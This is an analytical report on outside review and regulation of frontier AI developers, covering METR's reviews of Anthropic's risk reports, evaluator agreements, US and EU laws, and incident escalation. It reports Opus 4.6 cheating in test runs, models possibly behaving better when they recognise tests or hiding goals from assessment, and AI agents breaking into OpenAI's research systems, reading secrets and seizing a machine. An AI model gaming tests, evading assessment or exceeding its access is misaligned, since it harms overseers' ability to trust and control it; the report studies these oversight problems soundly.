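For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of its internal criticism. Anthropic staff also answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR thought the five deletions were reasonable, but that Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside. The deleted material did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

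METR agreed with the overall conclusion but not with all the reasoning. Its main worry was that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios, and METR expected models to notice this. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for the previous model, though the two sets of tests were run slightly differently. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment.

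Anthropic's private answers reassured METR in some ways and worried it in others. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic human check of that 4% reassured METR considerably. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems. The model probably performed worse on that test than the company had reported, which was good news, but the disclosure made METR think it more likely that other experiments had undetected problems.

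Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft. METR then withdrew eight criticisms, including two it had rated significant. One of the two disputed Anthropic's argument that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning, because METR thought they could plausibly arise at other stages of training. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. The extra monitoring would reduce the risk more than any change of wording, but would also cost more.

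### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's other review shows why it can be useful to have an outsider read the questionnaire. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the old research threshold, because the model had already reached the top scores on most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

The survey asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. The survey's title and wording also made it clear that the company was trying to rule the threshold out.

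Five of the 16 participants didn't give the lowest answer at first. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, but apparently not the 11 who had given the reassuring lowest answer, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR accepted in its March review that all five had changed their answers. But in its original May review, METR (2026) objected that one of them had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

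METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey count. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people it spoke to hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Its larger objection was that showing a model can't fully automate research doesn't show that the danger is low, because AI could dramatically speed up research while people still chose its direction. Correcting the survey would not resolve that objection.

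METR agreed with the report's conclusion, although it judged the report's evidence inadequate, because it also had evidence from outside the report. Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research, and METR had its own test results. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have upgraded some of its objections to "critical", its most serious rating.

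A reviewer who sees the report before the release can't use months of uneventful public use as evidence, and so will more often have to say that the company hasn't proved its case. That would be awkward for the company, but it would also be a fairer test of the argument, since the executives didn't have that evidence either when they decided to release the model.

### Who controls what gets published

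Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer should write a public report on whether the Risk Report contains enough information to assess the risks and whether its reasoning is sound. The reviewer should also explain any disagreements with its main claims and suggest ways to reduce the risks further. Reviewers also judge whether the redactions were justified and whether the redacted material affects any of their disagreements. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

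METR's spring reviews had weaker protection. Anthropic could veto either of them because the two organisations were still trying out the process. It didn't use the veto, and its checks led to only one change, vaguer wording in a minor criticism. METR could say publicly throughout that it was conducting a review, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. Even so, a veto makes the published record hard to interpret, because outsiders see only the reviews the company allowed.

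OpenAI kept tighter control over a pilot in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. They worked from 21 July to 11 August and found several. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers couldn't reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

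The pilot ended about three weeks before OpenAI released Astra, and the summary came out seven weeks after the release. Some delay is reasonable, because nobody should publish a way around a safeguard before the company has repaired it. But the summary left out whether the repairs worked, which is what a customer would most want to know. OpenAI could have paid the same two researchers to come back for a few days and test the repairs.

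### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. When a report raises a question, an embedded evaluator can check the underlying logs without waiting for someone to prepare a document. Embedding may also solve part of the timing problem, because an evaluator already inside the company can examine a model during training.

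Settling what the pledge meant took some bargaining. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR then proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose limits on their access and any redactions. For experiments, it wanted evaluators to have access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying the same question.

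Anthropic announced its terms for METR's access the day after METR's proposal. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can still require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

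Other evaluators at Anthropic get less. The company is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can dispute redactions publicly |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in tier 1. It is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web considered that chapter the most serious part of the report because it disclosed that contractors had used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the usual bioweapon filters. SecureBio is therefore reviewing what may be the report's worst disclosure, but can publish only with Anthropic's permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio better terms after this review. Biological details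 can be dangerous to publish, which is a reason to start new reviewers under tight restrictions, but narrow redactions would deal with that danger just as well.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the assessors will get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and will be able to talk to the staff responsible. That is far more access than outside testers usually get.

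| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
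| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

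Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored an alarm for a week. If the logs don't show it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it can also keep true accounts out of the report when nobody recorded what happened.

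METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organizations agreeing on what it will cover. Transluce has six weeks for its initial work. It and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would examine, among other things, how test results affect release decisions. The follow-up is closer to a review of the escalation process than anything else OpenAI has announced.

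The published terms don't give any of the four the power to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release. Goodfire is hardly a reviewer in the ordinary sense, since its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi compares its role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Under Anthropic's rules, the Trust would have good reason to ask about such a reviewer.

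Critics mostly object that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators examine and in many cases approves each member of the team. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers, who may have a grievance because OpenAI had recently dismissed them but who also know where it could hide things, said that the arrangement would make hiding things easy.

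OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, and short pilots are a sensible way to find out what goes wrong. But the agreements still give assessors far less access than employees have. Unlike employees, assessors can't join a conversation by chance and learn about a problem that nobody thought to put in a scope document.

### Whether advice is enough

The case for advisory review is that companies have responded to it. Anthropic rewrote parts of its sabotage report, and OpenAI repaired its monitoring. Anthropic's terms for METR also gave the company a full veto in March but none in October, which suggests that a reviewer who behaves well can get better terms. Executives who know that a competent outsider will read the questionnaire may also write a better one, although nobody can measure that effect.

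Most of these changes concern documents and software. None of the reviews described here is known to have delayed a release, and most started too late to do so. The strongest evidence would be a company saying publicly that it held back a model because of an outsider's objection. OpenAI came fairly close when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it attributed the decision to its own standards.

The objection is that reviewers come to depend on the companies they review. Payment is the obvious reason, but access may matter more here, because a group that studies frontier models has little to study if the few developers stop inviting it. METR's published criticism is blunt, which suggests that depending on access has not made it timid. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR's private reports to the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report led to a public version over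 which the companies had no editorial control, although they could decide which of their unpublished evidence it disclosed.

A reviewer's dependence on the company probably does more damage before the work starts than afterwards. A reviewer who would never soften a finding may still accept a narrower question to gain access, as METR did at OpenAI. Readers then see a frank answer to a question the company was comfortable with. The easiest remedy is to publish what the reviewer asked to examine next to what the company agreed to. OpenAI partly did this when it admitted in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. A better remedy would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for a body like the Trust to choose reviewers for fixed terms, so that no company could punish an unfavorable review by declining to renew the contract.

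An outside review team also needs enough people to read what the company gives it, because a company can overwhelm a small team without hiding anything. After the Hugging Face incident, the outside team had six days on site and so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

A company can make outside findings count without giving reviewers a veto. It could promise that if a reviewer rates an objection "critical", the decision goes to the board, and the model stays at its current stage of release until the directors have answered the objection in writing. METR already uses such a scale and never gave the top rating in its reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports, so the rule would not have delayed anything yet. The review would have to happen before the release. The rule would also give reviewers some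 reason to worry about the consequences of a "critical" rating, and a little worry is appropriate, provided that the company can't drop them for giving one.

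## What governments require: disclosure, audits and testing before release

None of the outside reviewers described so far can stop a release. Governments could give someone that power, but most existing laws only require a developer to publish its safety rules, name people who answer for them, or hire an auditor to check whether it followed them. The United States government has gone further by testing models itself before their release, though the scheme is formally voluntary.

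| Rule | Main requirement | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks; give the European Commission documents and access | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
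| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California, plus registration | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Registration and incident reports, then a framework and a yearly audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| California SB 813 | Nothing from developers; the state sets criteria for expert verifiers | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None for developers |
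| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

The American fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million.

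### Publishing a framework and keeping to it

Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, use of outside assessors and internal governance. The subject closest to an escalation rule is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

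California leaves the content of that review to the developer but makes the company liable for breaking its own rules. The law doesn't require a board to take part or set a level of risk at which the company must stop. In the hypothetical virus case, suppose the published framework says a launch needs the safety committee's approval. If the chief executive launches without it, the company has broken the law as well as its policy, and the state's attorney general can sue. If the framework says only that the committee "may review" launches, the same launch probably violates neither the policy nor the law.

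A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to keep the framework vague. California law does little to discourage this. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can weaken a rule up to 30 days before explaining why.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways, by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover a system that wrongly refuses benefits to thousands of people, regardless of how much harm it does.

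When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. For models it uses internally, it sends summaries of any risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The state therefore receives notification, but possibly long after employees have started using the model.

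New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sets similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. One change, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes, defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, so the heaviest duties now fall on fewer companies.

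New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This may be the most useful difference from California, because the office could, for example, clarify what counts as an adequate review before release without needing a new law.

Supporters of disclosure argue that legislators don't yet know enough to set better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The report presents the law as a first step and calls for stronger evaluation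 and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government.

One objection to disclosure rules is that a company can disclose a danger and go ahead anyway. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a safety regime that depends on the judgment of a few chief executives is not really a safety regime. She was writing about federal plans, but the objection also applies to state disclosure laws. A developer could comply with SB 53 and still release a model it had honestly reported as seriously dangerous, provided it had never promised to stop at that level of danger.

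Both sides have a point, and their disagreement is partly about timing. Published frameworks let outsiders compare what companies promise, and much of the criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic in earlier sections would have been impossible without them. But the evidence helps legislators write future laws, which may come too late to prevent a dangerous release. It seems reasonable to rely on disclosure for risks that a company can correct after release, but not for an irreversible decision, such as publishing the weights of a model that can help make a virus.

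### Naming who is responsible

New York and Illinois require large developers to register. In New York, a developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details, and names its owners if few people hold its shares. Developers also share the cost of running the scheme. Illinois has a similar rule from 1 January 2027, and a developer that ignores it can face a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the fees it owes.

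These statements give a regulator a contact, which is useful in an emergency, but that person may be a lawyer with no say over releases. Registration alone therefore does little to establish who is accountable for a decision.

Illinois also comes a little closer to examining the people who make decisions. From 2028, an auditor must assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out its framework. The word "empowerment" lets an auditor ask whether the person in charge of safety can actually refuse anything. However, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law doesn't otherwise define internal controls. An auditor could therefore ask for proof that the safety chief once delayed a launch, or ask only for an organisation chart.

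The European Union has the most detailed scheme. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" than for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce severe risks and protect its weights.

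The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show this by some other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter divides responsibility for severe risks as follows:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
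|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board in its supervisory role, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research and product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with this work and checking it | At least one executive who does not run those activities |
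| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

A company is presumed to meet the Code's requirement if it follows this division as appropriate for its risks, but it can choose another arrangement that serves the same purpose. It also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

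The third row is worth copying even outside Europe. In the virus case, the product chief would be responsible for managing the risk, and a second executive with no sales target would check the work. That executive could tell the board's committee that hired testers had got past the filter twice. But the Code doesn't give the executive or the committee a veto. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves.

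A company can also assign oversight to a body with little influence over the decision, as OpenAI may have done with the board of its Irish subsidiary. A subsidiary's directors can't normally overrule the parent company's chief executive, so their oversight would be much more effective if the parent's safety committee received the same reports.

### Hiring an independent auditor

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. Cooley (2026) gives 2028 as the start of the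 whole law, but a company that has to register in 2027 would be late if it relied on that date.

Every year, the auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks. The report must identify material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

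This audit checks whether the company followed its own rules. In the virus case, an auditor could find that the company broke its rule by launching without the committee's approval. If the company had no such rule, the auditor could report full compliance even though the launch was reckless. The law requires the framework to cover thresholds and safeguards, but a company can still pass with a weak framework.

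The audit also comes too late to affect most releases. Suppose a company breaks its framework on 10 January 2028 and receives the audit report on 1 December. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, so the public might not learn of the breach until 31 December, almost a year later. An annual audit is therefore better at changing a company's future behavior than at stopping a bad launch.

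Illinois may not see everything the auditor found. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any Illinois body to see the original, although the developer must keep it while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. An investigator with ordinary legal powers might still obtain it. A simpler rule would have given the state the full report in confidence and the public the redacted one.

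Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" because they expose gaps between policy and practice. It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers secret. This advice is ordinary, but the same concern can weaken an audit, because staff who expect their answers to become evidence may write less down or send more of it through the lawyers.

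Illinois lets a developer comply by following federal rules that state officials have designated as equivalent, but only if those rules also include independent audits. California and New York have similar provisions without that condition.

### Who checks the auditors

California doesn't require frontier developers to undergo audits, but two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 bars anyone from offering or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. "State law" probably means California law, so an auditor who worked only on Illinois compliance might not have to register.

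The auditor must not check its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Someone who held a relevant job at the developer can't join the audit for 12 months after leaving. The audit report must disclose important gaps in the auditor's access, which would have helped in several of the voluntary reviews described earlier. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years.

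The law is weaker on jobs after the audit. An individual auditor can't negotiate for work with the developer during an audit, but could take a job there the week after finishing it. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months. Few people have the right skills, and a long ban might have discouraged some of them from auditing. Without one, though, an auditor may hesitate to offend a future employer.

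Registration doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. An applicant describes its services in up to 500 words and submits its procedures, and the state publishes the information with a notice that it does not endorse the applicant. The agency may investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their profession's standards instead, which should make it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the market.

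Senate Bill 813 sets stricter standards for a smaller group, "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must publish criteria for these organizations by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and can manage conflicts of interest. The working groups that advise the agency will include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

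Companies don't have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, who promoted the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Their main incentive to do so is that if someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under the new standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Virginia has told its officials to study this approach, and a draft federal bill would require large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers.

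Private auditors can come to depend on their clients, just as voluntary reviewers can. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill was premature because AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. In reply, a supporter from the Transparency Coalition pointed to financial accounts, which investors trust partly because outsiders audit them.

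The comparison with accounting supports both sides, because financial auditors became useful with the help of detailed accounting standards but still miss frauds. An AI auditor can already check simple facts, such as whether a committee met before a launch or whether staff ran the tests that the framework requires. Its judgment that a model is safe would be much less reliable, because experts still disagree about what some tests show. Illinois was therefore sensible to start with compliance, provided that readers don't mistake a clean audit for proof that the model is safe.

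The EU's Code also requires a company that signs it to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The company can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe, with respect to the risk in question, as a suitable model that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds no one qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

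The second exception is realistic because few such evaluators exist, but a company could exploit it by offering poor access or pay. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could discourage this by asking to see what the company offered. It can also judge the results better than Illinois can, because a company that signs the Code must normally give the office an unredacted report on each such model by the time the model goes on the market. The office can accept a delay of up to 15 working days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

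Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She wants measurement standards, a duty to fix the problems that testers find and a clear division of responsibility. None of the American state laws combines all three. In Illinois, for instance, an auditor recommends improvements, but the law has no separate penalty for ignoring them. To penalise a company, the attorney general would have to show that it broke its framework or some other duty.

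### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 contains some of the same ideas but is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work.

The accord is still useful. A board committee with a clear duty can ask management for evidence it would otherwise never see, and shareholders and journalists can hold a company to a commitment it signed publicly. The accord also covers companies with very different structures, including some whose boards had not previously given AI safety special attention. But the details matter more than the signature, especially whether the committee can refuse a release and who chooses the auditor.

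OpenAI took the most visible step since then in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, partly because of the accord. But none of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own rules, as an auditor of internal controls normally would.

Anthropic's October agreement with METR may serve the same purpose, but before the accord existed the company had already promised to embed evaluators. The other four signatories are harder to judge. The accord requires no reports, so a company could fail to hire an auditor without the public finding out. The signatories could easily fix this if each published its auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the powers of its board committee.

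### Testing by the state before release

The federal government had tested AI models for some time before it began to influence their release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, mostly for national security risks. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That month, according to Hatheway, the administration was considering a larger scheme in which intelligence and cybersecurity officials would review models but not necessarily be able to block them.

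In June, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that created a formally voluntary, partly classified programme for testing frontier models. Within weeks, the administration revoked public access to Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* recounts both cases and concludes that the programme had become a licensing system in practice.

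Officials limited who could use GPT-5.6, a new model, much as a company's own safety committee might. Fable 5 was already available to customers when officials withdrew it. Outsiders had no published standard for judging either decision.

Hyperdimensional, written by an OpenAI employee who used to advise the White House on AI, doesn't dispute that the dangers are serious, but complains that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. It predicted that the government would therefore refuse every request for a general release until there was a safety standard. It also argued that delay is expensive, because developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months, and that companies can't improve safeguards properly without observing public use.

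His employer had a direct interest in the outcome, and the strongest version of his prediction, that officials would always say no, now looks wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after the administration reviewed it. Officials had either developed some standard by then or were willing to decide without one. The administration still hadn't published its criteria, so the release doesn't weaken the complaint that developers and the public can't tell how officials decide.

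Calling the review "voluntary" also doesn't settle whether it amounts to an approval step, because a developer can legally refuse a request and still fear losing federal contracts or facing harsher measures later. The clearest test would be a company that released a model over the government's objection and suffered no repercussions, but neither case from June fits that description. A developer planning a release should probably treat the review as a possible approval step and leave time for it.

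Before the order, Hatheway had nearly the opposite worry. She argued that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that a working group designed with the companies under review would lack independence. The restrictions in June showed that the review could have consequences, but they didn't resolve her concern about independence. Because the process is classified, outsiders can't tell whether officials are too lenient, too strict or favoring some companies.

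The European Commission has the legal power to demand documents from a model's provider, and it can evaluate the model if these aren't enough or a systemic risk needs investigating. It doesn't license models in advance. For an evaluation, the Commission may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of turnover, which the EU's Court of Justice can review.

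The American process can therefore act sooner, while the European one is easier to predict and challenge. A government could combine the two by publishing its criteria, keeping dangerous test details secret, and setting a deadline for a written answer. It would have to decide what happens if the deadline passes without one. In June, the model seems to have stayed restricted by default. That is the right default for a model that might help with mass murder, but a poor one if officials have nobody available to read the tests.

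### Whether agencies have the staff

Hyperdimensional claims that in June none of the people its author knew in the administration had experience developing frontier AI. The government had recently hired someone from the industry to run CAISI, but senior officials dismissed him within days. The rest of CAISI's staff were reportedly under orders not to work, or even talk to other agencies, for much of the time the government was responding to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities. If that account is right, the government had technical staff and failed to use them.

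Recruitment is a longer-term problem. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into the private sector, where pay is far higher, and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. She proposes research institutes, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would test models independently of the companies and the intelligence agencies. The institutes would still need the companies' cooperation or a law that compels access.

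California and Illinois send their reports to emergency management agencies, which know how to respond to disasters but have had little reason to employ people who can interpret tests of AI models. California appears to be building this expertise, since someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* now works at its Office of Emergency Services. New York chose its financial regulator, which is used to supervising powerful companies. New York and Illinois will both charge developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their agencies' funding won't depend entirely on the state budget.

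Staff shortages are the main argument for letting private bodies do the testing while the state keeps the power to act on the results. In September, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers.

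A private testing body could pay enough to hire good testers, but the companies it tests would also be funding it. The state would still need a few experts of its own to notice when the private testers have tested for the wrong things. That team would be much smaller than one that tests every model, and the state could reasonably give it a narrow power to hold a release for a fixed period when an evaluator reports a critical danger, and to publish the reason once the risk has passed.

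State laws may not last long enough for anyone to learn which arrangement works best. The White House issued an order in December 2025 to combat state regulation of AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaces the state laws with a weaker national one, the duty to hire an auditor could end before the first Illinois audit takes place.

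## Escalating during an incident

A board can take weeks over a release because the model stays off the market until the directors decide. During an incident, the harm continues while people wait for a decision, so somebody on duty has to act before the board does. On 19 July 2026, a security alarm went off at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, were breaking into the company's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff began stopping the agents' tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of a machine they were running on. Few boards could have met that quickly, and the directors would have known less than the engineers investigating the alarm.

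A board can decide in advance who may stop a run without permission, whom the company must tell and by when, and who may restart the run. Stopping should require as few people as possible, since a mistaken stop usually wastes some computing time, while a mistaken delay may cause irreversible harm. A restart can usually wait a few days for a proper review.

### Stopping without permission

As a hypothetical example, suppose that pausing a run costs $200,000 in idle computers and lost work, and that failing to stop a real break-in costs $50 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.4%, so an engineer who is 95% sure the alarm is false should still pause the run. Many engineers wouldn't, because they would have to explain the idle computers to their colleagues. A written rule can make pausing the default and protect the person who does it.

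OpenAI's staff made a different choice on 27 June, three weeks before the July alarm, when they let a hacking test continue after tracing an earlier alarm to it. The test's agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but tracing the alarm to a hacking test could easily have seemed reassuring, even though it did not show that the alarm was false.

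The person with authority to stop a run also needs to be able to find everything running. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of internal models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. The company is now building a tool that can halt tests across the whole organisation.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI published a stricter rule on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system flagging concerning activity.

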